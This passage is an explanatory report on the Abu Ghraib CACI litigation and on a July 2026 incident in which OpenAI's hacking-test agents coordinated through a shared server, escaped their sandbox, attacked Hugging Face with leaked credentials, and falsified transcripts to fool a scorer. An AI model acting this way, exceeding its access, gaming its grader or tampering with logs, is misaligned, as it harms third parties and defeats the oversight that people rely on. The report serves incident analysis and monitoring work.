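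Two of the men testified in person, and the jury saw the third in a recorded deposition. Much of the evidence of a conspiracy concerned Steven Stefanowicz, CACI's assistant site manager. Taguba testified that guards had told him Stefanowicz instructed them how to prepare prisoners for interrogation. The jury also heard the finding in Taguba's report that Stefanowicz "clearly knew his instructions equated to physical abuse". Fay described an incident in which Stefanowicz gave directions from upstairs while an army sergeant frightened a prisoner with a dog. Ivan Frederick, a guard, recalled interrogators telling guards to strip prisoners and put them in women's clothing to get them to talk. There was also evidence that CACI's headquarters had received reports of abuse in October 2003 and done nothing to stop it.

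CACI objected to the use of the two generals' reports. A witness normally can't tell a jury what somebody else said, but federal courts make an exception for the findings of an official investigation unless there is reason to distrust them. CACI pointed out that both generals had relied on statements army detectives took from people who were under suspicion. This was a reasonable concern, particularly about Taguba's report, because he had not questioned those witnesses again. But the trial judge had reviewed the reports and decided which parts to admit, and the appeals court noted that CACI had not identified any passage the judge should have excluded.

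CACI's other main defence was that the army had effectively borrowed its employees and was responsible for them. A contract, an army memorandum and an organisation chart all put CACI's interrogators under military command, but witnesses described a looser arrangement. CACI's site manager, Dan Porvaznik, testified that he had watched interrogations, sometimes reviewed the plans and reports for them, and would have stopped any physical abuse he saw. During its deliberations the jury asked whether control meant "full control or some control". The judge told the jurors to decide whether the army alone, or the army and CACI together, had the power to control the interrogation work, and they found against the company.

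### What the state kept secret

The jury never saw the records that would have shown most directly what happened to the three men. The government invoked the state secrets privilege, which lets it keep evidence out of court if disclosure would harm national security. According to CACI, the withheld material included the interrogators' names and training, the army's approved plans for questioning each man, and the reports written after each session. Interrogators testified by telephone under false names.

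CACI argued that this made a fair trial impossible. The appeals court agreed that it had put the company at a disadvantage, but considered the evidence CACI could still present enough for a fair trial. Nine interrogators and interpreters had been able to deny the abuse, and the company had presented plenty of evidence about the army's chain of command.

The secrecy could have hurt either side. The plans might have shown that the army approved everything, which would have helped CACI, or that CACI's interrogators ignored their instructions. The government decided what to withhold, and it had the least to lose. CACI had tried to make the government pay any damages, but the appeals court held that the government was immune from suit.

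### The end of the verdict

The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit upheld the award on 12 March 2026 by two votes to one. The verdict then fell for reasons unrelated to the evidence. The men had sued under the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that lets foreigners bring certain claims in American courts for violations of international law. Since 2004 the Supreme Court had left room for a few modern human rights claims, but in June 2026 it decided in *Cisco Systems v. Doe* that courts could no longer create them. According to the Transnational Litigation Blog's *Fallout from Cisco in Human Rights Cases, Part I* (2026), the justices left open only claims corresponding to three offences that lawyers recognised in the eighteenth century: piracy, violating a safe conduct and infringing the rights of ambassadors.

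The three men argued that their case was analogous to piracy. They said CACI had committed cruel acts for profit, without any government's authority, in a place no foreign state controlled. In March the appeals court had itself compared the defendants to pirates. On 28 August, in a second decision, *Al Shimari v. CACI Premier Technology, Incorporated* (2026), the same three judges reversed the judgment and ordered the trial court to dismiss the case. They did not question the jury's findings about what had happened at Abu Ghraib.

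On 30 November the men's lawyers announced that they had asked the Supreme Court to restore the verdict. They argue that the case meets the conditions the justices left in place in June (Center for Constitutional Rights, *Iraqis Tortured at Abu Ghraib Ask Supreme Court to Restore Historic Verdict*, 2026). The petition was still pending in early December.

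## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026: whose logs revealed it

The Abu Ghraib investigators worked mostly from records that one government had made and still held. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, both companies had their own records of the attack. Hugging Face discovered the attack first, from its own logs, although OpenAI had been recording its agents throughout and some of its staff had seen signs of trouble since late May.

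The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. Each of its 898 tasks asks an agent to attack a practice program and bring back a hidden code, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI had switched off the safety filters it uses for customers to measure the most its models could do. An experimental model that only a few OpenAI researchers used did most of the damage, and GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, did some. There were 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some of these may be impossible. Agents that got stuck on them often looked for ways to cheat. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board came from those 198.

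### What OpenAI's staff saw beforehand

The trouble began in training, two months before the attack. On 12 May an agent that could not reach a file it needed left a note on the package server asking other agents to upload it. The next day other agents found such notes and began leaving their own. By 26 May some had found a way onto the internet through the same server, partly with information from the notes. That day, six weeks before the attack, agents also found six login tokens that Hugging Face users had accidentally made public, and used those users' accounts to create a repository, a store of shared files, on Hugging Face's site. OpenAI has no evidence that this led to the July attack.

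Around then an internal team saw an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet when they weren't allowed to. OpenAI does not name the team or say what the team did next. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary of the technical report, explains only that the company did not yet understand the wider implications. The observation most likely went no further because OpenAI had no clear rule for such a case. An agent leaving notes on a server may have looked more like an odd research result than a security incident. In August the company promised to define which agent behaviours staff must escalate, including unauthorised coordination between agents.

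The next signal came on 27 June, a day after agents had gained administrator's rights over the package server, when a security tool raised an alert about systematic probing inside the research network. The people who responded got the explanation largely right. They traced the probing to an ExploitGym test and noted that agents were using the package server as an improvised message board and as a route to other parts of the network. The on-call staff then advised that there was no need to stop the test.

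OpenAI does not give their reasons. But a hacking test is supposed to produce hacking, so an alert traced to one can easily look like a false alarm. The test explained where the probing came from, but not why agents that should have been working alone were passing each other notes. This alert fared better than most records in the Abu Ghraib files. Software recorded the event, and people with enough authority to recommend stopping the run read the alert within a day, but they do not seem to have understood how serious it was.

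The agents carried on, and late on 4 July their traffic overloaded the package server and crashed it. While restoring it on 5 July, responders found an unauthorised administrator account and software the agents had installed. They opened a security incident, took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and closed the weakness the agents had used. The next day OpenAI reported the weakness to the maker of the server software, and on 7 July it restarted its hacking tests.

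The leaders in charge of this response did not know about the message board, although the on-call staff had identified it eight days earlier. The leaders had evidence of a break-in through faulty software, and they fixed the software. The most important detail had been lost as staff passed the news up to them. Similarly, when news of the guards' photographs reached Rumsfeld in January 2004, it mentioned only that abuse had been reported.

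Rebuilding the server happened to wipe the agents' message board. Responders had preserved the old server's storage, so the board's contents presumably survived as evidence. But nobody had dealt with the reasons the agents had built the board, and on 8 July the agents regained internet access and set up another.

The models' chains of thought were the most informative record, but nobody was reading them. OpenAI already had AI monitors reading chains of thought in many of its training runs and in most of its staff's use of coding agents, but it did not run them on these tests.

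### A weekend at Hugging Face

The agents first got data out of Hugging Face's production servers early on Saturday, 11 July. By Monday they had run commands on dozens of machines, collected credentials for several internal systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

Hugging Face's security tools produce far more warnings than its staff can read, so the company uses a language model to sort them. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits this system with connecting several warnings and flagging the attack. The detection seems to have been slow. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the consultancy noze's summary of the company's later and longer report, says that several tools gave signals during the attack but that the company did not raise their priority or piece them together in time. The disclosure adds that Hugging Face has since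 changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches somebody within minutes "any day of the week", which suggests that the weekend had delayed the response. The last agent action that the company recovered dates from Monday at 14:14 UTC, after the security team had cut off the agents' network access.

Hugging Face therefore nearly failed in the same way as OpenAI, by leaving the record unread. Unlike OpenAI, it had a strong reason to act once somebody read it, because its own systems had been damaged.

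On Thursday, 16 July, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI system had carried out the whole attack and reached some internal datasets and credentials. The company was still checking whether the attack had affected customers' data, and had reported it to law enforcement. It did not know which model had powered the agents, or whether this was a commercial model that someone had tricked into misbehaving or a free one without restrictions.

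### Rebuilding 17,600 actions

On 27 July Hugging Face followed up with *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), a detailed timeline. Much of the evidence for it came from a third party's machine. Before attacking Hugging Face, the agents had taken over an application that a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, was running on Modal's service, and they used it as a base. While Hugging Face was shutting the attack down, its staff retrieved some of the agents' logs from this base. According to the company's description, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), it recovered about 17,600 actions, grouped them into some 6,280 clusters and compared them with its own platform's logs.

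These logs were a private record if the agents wrote them for their own use, or an outside record if the application kept them automatically. In either case, OpenAI did not control the copy that Hugging Face took.

The logs from the base also covered events that Hugging Face could not have seen from inside its own network. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, an animated replay of the attack, puts the total at 17,613 actions. noze's daily figures add up to the same total and show that more than a quarter of the actions (4,914) took place on 9 and 10 July, when the agents were preparing and had not yet reached the production servers. The busiest day was Saturday 11 July, with 7,677 actions.

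Nobody could have worked through the logs by hand in a reasonable time. In *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, skybrian reposts the company's explanation that most of the logged actions led nowhere and that the successful ones were hidden among thousands of failures. Hugging Face first gave the logs to commercial AI models, but the models' safety filters blocked them because they were full of real attack commands and the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company then ran GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, on its own computers and finished in hours an analysis that would usually have taken days.

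This also kept the evidence in Hugging Face's custody. If it had sent the logs to a model on OpenAI's servers, it would have given them to the company whose agents had attacked it, when neither company yet knew where the attack had come from.

Some of the logs were unreadable at first because the agents had encrypted much of what they sent. By noze's account, a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen passwords and keys, and the team found the rest after working out how to decode the messages. An auditor who checked only that the logs were complete and unaltered would have passed them.

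What an AI agent writes about its own work may also be unreliable. SANS, a security training organisation, published a comment by a co-author of a post-mortem of the incident for corporate security chiefs. The co-author warned that attackers of this kind unintentionally fabricate evidence in bulk, and advised companies to rebuild their systems from clean copies instead of tracing a "possibly hallucinated attack path". Hugging Face could check the agents' actions on its own servers against logs that the agents had not written, but it had much less to check the first two days against.

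OpenAI's records can partly fill that gap, though they do not fully agree with Hugging Face's. According to noze, Hugging Face's timeline shows agents running commands with full administrator rights on the Modal customer's application from 04:01 UTC on 9 July. OpenAI's chronology dates the first command there to 08:30 and the first confirmed administrator access to 11:34. OpenAI may have listed only what it could confirm from its own transcripts. Its chronology also records that at 03:32 an agent posted complete instructions for taking over the application, which fits Hugging Face's earlier time better. The discrepancy is minor, but only someone with both records could have noticed it.

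Hugging Face's evidence was weakest on who had attacked and why. It wrote about "the agent", whereas METR's outside inquiry later counted about 700 agents. It also concluded that the aim was to steal the answers to the test, but OpenAI's transcripts show that most of the agents already had their flags, which they had worked out by cheating. Their written reasoning shows that they expected the grader to check how they had got the flags, and many kept attacking Hugging Face for days because of this. OpenAI's grader made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

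### The credentials that matched

On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, OpenAI, a customer, contacted the company to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. By then OpenAI had transcripts of the agents carrying out the attack and Hugging Face had logs of the damage, but neither company knew that the other had the records it lacked.

Two days later, at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, an OpenAI security tool flagged unusual requests from accounts connected with the package server. Responders traced the requests to ExploitGym and began stopping the tests at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, the agents read 956 stored secrets, including passwords and keys, from OpenAI's own systems.

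Investigators then found that agents had been storing files in somebody's account at an online storage company, which OpenAI calls "Organization 1". The investigators preserved the files and, on 20 July, found Hugging Face credentials among them. When OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials, Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while cleaning up after the attack. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, calls this his favourite detail because it was how OpenAI learned that its own models were responsible.

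On its own, the match was good evidence but not conclusive. A credential is usually a long random string, so two investigators are very unlikely to find the same one by chance. But the agents had started with publicly exposed credentials, which an unrelated thief could also have found, and OpenAI does not say whether the two that matched were of this kind. Hugging Face's investigation also found the same storage account and the network name of OpenAI's package server. An unrelated attacker would have had no obvious reason to use that name.

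Hugging Face therefore had a clue to the attacker's identity in its own evidence by 20 July at the latest. The name may not have clearly identified OpenAI, or staff may not have reached it among the thousands of entries. The name became useful when someone at OpenAI could recognise it.

### Would OpenAI have found out on its own?

The 19 July alert alone would not have revealed the harm to Hugging Face. Activity inside OpenAI's network set it off six days after Hugging Face had shut the agents out. That activity was not part of the attack, and OpenAI says nothing in the alert pointed to Hugging Face.

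Even if Hugging Face had noticed nothing, the investigation that followed might well have revealed the break-in. OpenAI would still have found the storage account and the credentials in it, and it would probably still have asked Hugging Face to revoke them, since it did so before it knew of any connection. Hugging Face would then have had a reason to search its logs for those credentials. It could have discovered the break-in about a week late, and agents could have kept using their access until OpenAI stopped the tests.

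This version of events requires some luck. The agents had to leave the credentials where investigators would look, and the investigators had to contact the company that owned the credentials. OpenAI's response two weeks earlier is a reason for doubt. Responders knew on 5 July that agents had taken control of an internet-connected server, but OpenAI restarted the tests within two days, and its report describes no search at that point for victims outside the company.

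Anyone who read the right transcripts would have discovered the attack. One agent wrote that it was attacking a third party with a leaked token, which it called "arguably unauthorized", and carried on. Another saw on the message board what the others were doing, called it "clearly unethical" and refused to join in. When OpenAI searched its records after 20 July, it found that agents had also used four accounts on four other services during the attack, and a few more accounts during other tests. It began notifying the services. OpenAI's records could reveal harm to outsiders, but the company did not know how much it needed to look for until Hugging Face replied.

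OpenAI says that the monitoring it had in place by August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is plausible, given how openly the agents wrote about what they were doing. But the comparison favours the monitors, because OpenAI had used hindsight from the incident to make them better at catching this behaviour. An alert also does not stop a test by itself, and the test continued after the alert on 27 June reached the right people.

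### What OpenAI told the public

OpenAI (2026) announced its models' role on 21 July, one day after the credentials matched. Its security team had caught agents attacking OpenAI, after the attack on Hugging Face was over. But the post describes how the models reached Hugging Face's servers and then says that the team "discovered this anomalous activity internally", so a reader could easily have concluded that OpenAI had caught the Hugging Face intrusion itself. The post credits Hugging Face with detecting and stopping the activity on its own systems, but does not mention the signals from May, June or early July.

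Other AI executives soon demanded more details. On 24 July, Fortune (2026) reported that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had avoided journalists' questions about the incident because the company was still investigating, and that neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face had given the exact date of the attack. Hugging Face gave the date a few days later in its timeline, which OpenAI had contributed to and which ran to 23 printed pages (Fortune, 2026). At about the same time, OpenAI added seven bullet points to its own post.

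OpenAI gave a fuller account on 5 August in a talk at Black Hat, a security conference. Willison's timeline, which he put together from the video, starts with a training run on 7 May. It leaves out the alert of 27 June and the team that noticed the message board later in May, both of which are in the technical report of 26 August.

The technical report says that some early signals "could have" led to an earlier response, while the summary published the same day says they "should have", which admits fault.

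OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing the decision of 27 June, which no outsider could have found in Hugging Face's logs. But outsiders still cannot tell what else OpenAI's alerts and internal messages contain. CrowdStrike, a security firm, checked some key findings, but OpenAI had hired it to assist its lawyers. METR's inquiry did not cover how OpenAI had investigated or responded. Readers must therefore rely mostly on OpenAI's account of who saw the early signals and what they did about them.

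### The critics and the new rules

Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, argues that OpenAI suffered an ordinary failure of security operations. Its agents were meant to be isolated from each other, but they could all reach a shared server with an outside connection. Security engineers have known for decades that they should expect a sandbox to fail and limit the damage when it does. Horatau is right about the sandbox, but his title overstates the case. On 27 June the ordinary security tools worked and people identified the cause, but they misjudged it, perhaps because few of them had ever had to decide what it meant when test agents left each other messages.

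Schneier, a security expert, asked why nobody was charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. He compared the incident to the Morris worm, an experimental program that spread out of control across the early internet in 1988. But Robert Morris released his worm on purpose, while nobody at OpenAI sent the agents to Hugging Face, so a prosecutor would have trouble proving intent. A criminal investigation could still have let prosecutors demand the original alerts and staff messages through the courts, instead of relying on what OpenAI chose to publish.

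OpenAI accepts that weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings contributed to the incident. Its new rules require chain-of-thought monitoring for all training and testing in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For its more powerful Astra models, the requirement covers any work with tools. OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of a monitor finding something worrying. The most serious alerts page someone at any hour, and if staff cannot show within another 30 minutes that such an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the run.

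Under the new rule, the on-call staff would have needed a reason to let the June test continue, whereas at the time they apparently needed one to stop it. They could not have called the June alert false, because they had confirmed that the agents were doing what it indicated. But the rule applies only to the most serious alerts, and in August OpenAI was still working out how to rank alerts.

OpenAI also plans to specify which teams must take part in a response and who can approve restarting a test, which might have helped the leaders of the response on 5 July. It is building tools to stop every run of a given test at once and to end a test automatically if nobody answers a page. In October 2026 METR reported gaps in the system OpenAI used in July to monitor its internal agents, and OpenAI has since extended its monitoring further.

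These alerts all go to OpenAI's staff. Under the August plan, OpenAI will settle who decides whether to notify affected outsiders "where appropriate", so the next company in Hugging Face's position may still have to rely on its own logs.

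## The outside investigation of OpenAI's transcripts

Hugging Face's logs recorded what the agents had done to its servers, but only OpenAI had the transcripts that showed why. On 29 July 2026 OpenAI announced that METR and another AI safety organisation, Redwood Research, would assess how the models had behaved. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, did the work. They started at OpenAI's offices that evening and published their findings on 26 August. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), their report was 91 pages and OpenAI's own, published the same day, was 37.

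### What OpenAI agreed to

Shortly beforehand, METR had described what a thorough investigation of such an incident would need. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR said outsiders should be able to run the models involved and try to reproduce the behaviour, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. METR thought this could take weeks or months, but that a narrower investigation could establish some basic facts sooner.

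OpenAI agreed to a narrower investigation. It first offered two days on site, then extended this to six days over three visits. It also limited the investigators to the period from 26 June to 13 July. By OpenAI's account, an agent first gained administrator's rights over the package server on 26 June. The last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place on 13 July. Nearly all the evidence dated from 7 July or later. The investigators could not examine the training runs in which agents had first left each other notes, or the later break-in at OpenAI's own systems.

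METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions. Six were close to ones METR had proposed: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and whether they worked together. OpenAI added the seventh, whether the hacking test had contributed to the behaviour. The question was reasonable, since the test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs may be impossible to break in the intended way. It was also the question most likely to lead investigators to blame the test.

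The agreement left out three of METR's own topics, so the investigators could not look into whether the incident was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour. As a result, in at least one case they reported a possible explanation but could not follow it up. A researcher had mentioned that OpenAI trained agents to collaborate with other agents in certain situations, which might explain why so many followed instructions from strangers on a message board.

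The investigators also could not run the experimental model that accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI told them that it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. The investigators could read what the model had written in July, but they couldn't test how it would act in a similar situation.

METR took no payment from OpenAI, in line with its usual policy. It did accept free credits for running OpenAI's models and estimates that it used about $400,000 worth.

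OpenAI had the right to remove any non-public information from the report. The investigators had secured the right to describe the general terms of their work and to say whether OpenAI had removed anything important that they could not otherwise disclose. They say on the first page that it had not. However, OpenAI allowed them to publish thirty of the more than a hundred verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning in their private version, so they had to paraphrase others. They also edited the report's emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments.

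### Three visits

When the investigators arrived, OpenAI gave them about 80 transcripts and a partial reconstruction of the message board. They asked for more and received about 200 more transcripts, then the full copy of the board late on their last scheduled day. In a draft, they warned that they could not draw confident conclusions because they did not know how much was missing.

On 3 August the outside investigators sent OpenAI a detailed request for a fuller set of data. They also offered to go ahead with what they had, provided they could describe its limits. OpenAI chose the second option, saying that collecting everything would take much longer. But it invited them back two days later to ask about the data they already had.

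During that visit they tested how complete the transcripts were. They took 100 random messages from the board and tried to find who had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and only three of those came from agents whose transcripts they held. OpenAI searched more carefully and found six. It then repeated the test with a much larger sample and concluded that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity related to the attack.

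OpenAI had chosen those transcripts by searching for signs of particular steps in the break-in. The set looked ample but left out most of the activity, and the investigators could measure the gap only because they had a second record to compare it with. OpenAI itself confirmed the gap, and nothing suggests that it meant to hide the rest.

For the third visit, on 15 and 16 August, OpenAI used a simpler rule to select transcripts. It supplied every run of the test between 7 and 13 July, by either of the two models, that contained both the address of the main message board and the prefix agents put on their messages. These 1,196 transcripts brought the total to about 1,300.

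The extra data corrected some basic mistakes. The investigators had thought that a name that kept appearing in the messages referred to a phase of a large project, but it was the name of an agent that had handed out hundreds of assignments to others. More importantly, they learned that agents had falsified parts of their transcripts. Cotra writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that on their second-to-last day, the investigators discovered the agents' efforts to manipulate the logs. If OpenAI had kept to the original two days, the public would probably have received a report without this finding.

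### How much of the activity they had

OpenAI had copied the main message board on 20 July. The copy contained about 20 million files and folders, of which 1.2 million began with the agents' prefix. Most of these were fragments of larger files that agents had split to fit the board's length limit. After reassembling the fragments, the investigators had around 63,000 ordinary messages and 6,000 files, plus several thousand items they could not classify with confidence.

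They then repeated their test on the larger set of transcripts. They drew 100 messages at random from those sent between 7 and 13 July, leaving out file fragments, and had an AI model search every transcript for the point at which an agent had written each one. It found the exact action for 93. For six more it identified the likely author but not the action, usually because the message came from a stretch of activity missing from that agent's transcript. It could not find the author of the last one. (The detailed breakdown in the report adds up to 101, so there is a small slip somewhere.)

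Since 99 of the 100 messages came from agents in the set, the investigators concluded that those agents produced well over 95% of the activity on the board. But some of the agents' transcripts had gaps, so the investigators put the share of activity they could read at a little over 90%. Because a sample of 100 is fairly small, finding 93 is compatible with a true share of anywhere from about 86% to 97%.

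The method could also miss an agent that attacked Hugging Face without using the board. The investigators started from messages on the board, and OpenAI had selected most of the transcripts by searching for the board's address, so such an agent could be missing from both. The investigators found some agents exchanging information elsewhere, including through datasets on Hugging Face, but their searches suggested that this was a small minority of the communication.

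The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions. They showed roughly when each run began and ended, and OpenAI said it could not reconstruct the times of individual actions in the time available. So the investigators looked for moments when an agent had learned the real time, for instance by asking the computer for the date, and estimated the times in between. They tested the method by hiding known times and estimating them. In about 139,000 such tests, half the estimates were within about 12 seconds of the true time, and 99.8% were within five minutes. The largest error was about nine hours. OpenAI also looked up the true times of 20 actions, and the estimates matched them well.

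Brent Pack had faced much the same problem with the guards' cameras at Abu Ghraib, but he worked for an agency that had seized the evidence. The outside investigators had to ask the company they were investigating for the correct times.

### Falsified transcripts

The agents wanted to change their transcripts because they wrongly expected an automated scorer to read them and reject any flag obtained by cheating. At least 20% of the agents in the data expressed a clear interest in altering their transcripts, under a narrow definition. Earlier searches gave about 50%, but they used a looser definition that also counted some other ways of tampering with the scoring.

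Some agents partly succeeded. At least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, show a command that differs from what the computer did, or a result that the command did not produce. The investigators found only small, easily recognised tests, and saw no agent use the technique to hide something important. The true number is probably higher, because their search missed some cases they knew about. Elaborate falsification would also be harder to spot than a crude test.

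These entries were already false when the software recorded them, so comparing the transcript with an earlier copy would not expose them. An investigator has to find evidence outside the entry, such as the agent's reasoning or another machine's log of what actually ran.

Many agents also wanted to delete or rewrite earlier entries, especially the ones that showed them obtaining a flag illegitimately. They edited some log files they could reach, but this did not affect the transcripts, which OpenAI produced separately. The agents usually understood that these files were not the real transcripts, but some edited them anyway in case it helped. The investigators found no case of an agent changing an earlier entry in its real transcript. They could not rule it out, because a successful deletion might leave no trace and because agents broke into more of OpenAI's systems after 13 July.

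The agents seemed to make no effort to hide the tampering in their chains of thought, even though these were in the same transcripts. An agent would plan a falsification in plain words and then carry it out. The investigators are not sure why, but they think the agents may have learned that scorers don't look at the written reasoning, since OpenAI tries not to train its models on it. The chain of thought was the most useful evidence of the tampering. Given the finding that Ezell and colleagues cite, it might have been much less useful if OpenAI had penalised its models for writing about cheating.

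As far as the investigators could tell, agents falsified their transcripts only to deceive the scorer. They often reasoned about getting past automated security checks, but very rarely about deceiving people. The clearest examples of the latter involved Hugging Face. In one, an agent submitted harmful code to a private repository there and described it as a routine diagnostic.

This is reassuring about what the agents wanted, but less so about whether the transcripts can be trusted. Cotra points out that the techniques affected the same records a human reviewer might read, and altered some of the investigators' own data. She thinks the agents could easily have hidden more if they were trying to fool human investigators.

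### Agents that considered telling someone

The investigators also searched all the transcripts for agents that had tried to warn a person about the hacking or cheating, or had considered it. They found between three and six that had briefly considered it, but none did anything about it.

One agent reasoned that reporting exposed credentials was not its task. Another recognised that it was looking at a serious breach at a real company and considered whether it could notify anyone, but noted that there was no user to tell. Even the agents that noted they had no way to report did not look for one.

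Some agents raised their concerns on the message board instead. After seeing a private key in some logs, one agent called on the others to contain the problem urgently. Another had gained access to an email account and asked the board for permission to write to the owner of a restricted dataset. The agent that replied refused, saying this would be social engineering, meaning manipulating a person to get access, and the agent that had asked dropped the idea. The agent that refused had also found the stolen Hugging Face credentials and worked out the first successful attack with them.

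At Abu Ghraib, Darby could take his disc to the army's detectives. The agents apparently saw no comparable place to report. Because almost none of the hundreds of agents that joined the attack thought about telling anyone, a clearly marked way to alert staff would probably not have changed much, though it might have helped the few that did.

### What could still be missing

Most of the transcripts were missing a small part of the agent's activity. The software that ran the agents sometimes reset them to an earlier state, which erased recent entries from the transcript and from the agent's memory. Messages on the board survived the resets, and one agent reasoned about messages it found there that it had evidently written but did not remember. The investigators estimate that resets removed 3% to 4% of what the agents did after finding the board. Other transcripts seem to end too early, and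 nobody has publicly explained why.

The investigators also do not know why a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at about the same time early on 12 July. They suspect something outside the agents ended the runs. OpenAI's systems may well have recorded the cause, but the investigators had no direct access to them.

The outside investigators had very little material from before 7 July. OpenAI had replaced the package server, which wiped the earlier message board, and they saw only one transcript from before that date, which OpenAI supplied at their request. OpenAI assured them that they were not missing any critical steps from the days in between.

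Agents may have tampered with the main board before OpenAI copied it on 20 July. By then, they had gained administrator's rights over the group of machines that ran the package server. In the investigators' transcripts, agents tried to edit or delete messages but never succeeded. However, those transcripts don't cover the days just before the copy, when agents had wider access. The investigators think significant tampering is unlikely, partly because the agents had little reason to delete messages that were useful to them.

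One way to test for deletions would be to check whether each message that agents wrote in their transcripts was still on the board. The investigators built a list of about 110,000 messages from the transcripts for other purposes. This was far more than they found on the board, but they attribute the excess mainly to messages that agents had tried and failed to post, and to some double counting. They do not report using the list to look for deletions, and it was probably too rough for that.

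OpenAI supplied both the transcripts and the copy of the board, so comparing them is a good test for accidental gaps but a weaker one for deliberate removal. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and the investigators noticed no sign of redaction. The investigators took some technical details of the attack from Hugging Face's published timeline, but they do not describe checking the transcripts against Hugging Face's logs, which were the obvious outside record to use.

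### The model that read the transcripts

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long. A token is a short piece of text, on average a little less than a word. Even at a million tokens each, 1,300 transcripts would contain close to a billion words. A person reading 250 words a minute for eight hours every day would need more than twenty years to finish them.

The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents searched the transcripts for particular kinds of behaviour, followed up what they found and wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators themselves read many messages and some transcript excerpts, and checked what they could. OpenAI had to switch off some of the model's safety filters for this work. It also limited how fast the model could work, and raised that limit tenfold between the first visit and the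 third.

GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models in the attack and accounted for about 5% of the agents. The investigators call this a limitation. They did not catch it lying, but they doubt they would have noticed if it had, and they worried that reading transcripts full of agents colluding might make it more inclined to collude too.

The investigators caught the model making mistakes. One AI analyst left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another reported differences between two sets of transcripts that did not exist. The model also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. When it wrote up the harmful code submitted to Hugging Face, it did not make clear that the agent had been malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked a second AI analyst to review the case, it suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too worrying,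 partly because the other agents on the message board had approved of the behaviour.

These problems affect some findings more than others. The message-tracing result is fairly solid, because a person can check whether a message appears in a transcript. The finding that agents rarely tried to deceive people is much weaker, because it depends on an AI model recognising deception by agents much like itself, and the first search for deception had missed the falsified commands. The investigators also used the model to classify why 100 agents had joined the attack at its busiest hour. It classified 97 of them as seeking information about the scorer, but the investigators did not have time to check these results carefully.

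Hugging Face had used another developer's model on its own computers. Something similar at OpenAI, even for a few dozen transcripts, could have shown whether a different model noticed things that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed or excused. Other models make mistakes too, so this would not have solved the problem entirely. But the investigators say they could not have done a similar investigation in the time they had without AI help, and the numbers support this claim.

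### Was it independent?

In their summary, the investigators call OpenAI's provision of staff interviews and transcripts an "excellent precedent" for independent investigations of this kind. Nine OpenAI researchers spoke to them in some depth during a busy period. OpenAI also invited them back twice when they pointed out gaps in the data in their drafts, although it could have published the first version.

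Others objected to the word "independent". Fortune (2026) reported that Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, thought OpenAI's terms had made an independent investigation impossible. He compared it to investigating a plane crash after somebody had destroyed the wreckage, with only days to read the documents. According to Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026), many commentators asked why the investigators had only six days, and why OpenAI had kept them from examining the agents' earlier attempts to break out of their test environment.

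Wildeford's comparison is fair about the time but overstates the destruction. OpenAI had encrypted the main model but said it had not deleted it, and the investigators eventually got most of the relevant transcripts. Of the elements in METR's own description of a thorough investigation, they had nearly complete transcripts and interviews with staff, but no access to the main model or the training data. They could therefore establish a good deal about what the agents did and what they wrote while doing it, but very little about what made them behave that way.

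Confidentiality accounts for some of the restrictions. For example, OpenAI removed details of how it had trained and used the main model to protect its intellectual property. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI employee and now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, rejects this as a reason to limit access. In the institute's *After OpenAI's Bots Went Rogue, Watchdogs Were Kept on a Short Leash*, she points out that outsiders get access to nuclear and aircraft systems, whose makers also care about their intellectual property. She is right that secrecy and inspection can coexist, but regulators in those industries can usually demand access, whereas METR had to negotiate for it.

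Platformer, a technology newsletter, noted in OpenAI's favor that no American rule had required it to publish so much, and that letting in outside researchers was a further voluntary step. OpenAI deserves some credit for this, but it can also refuse next time. The investigators write in a footnote that METR depends on strong working relationships with AI companies, and that they knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again. These concerns affected their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions.

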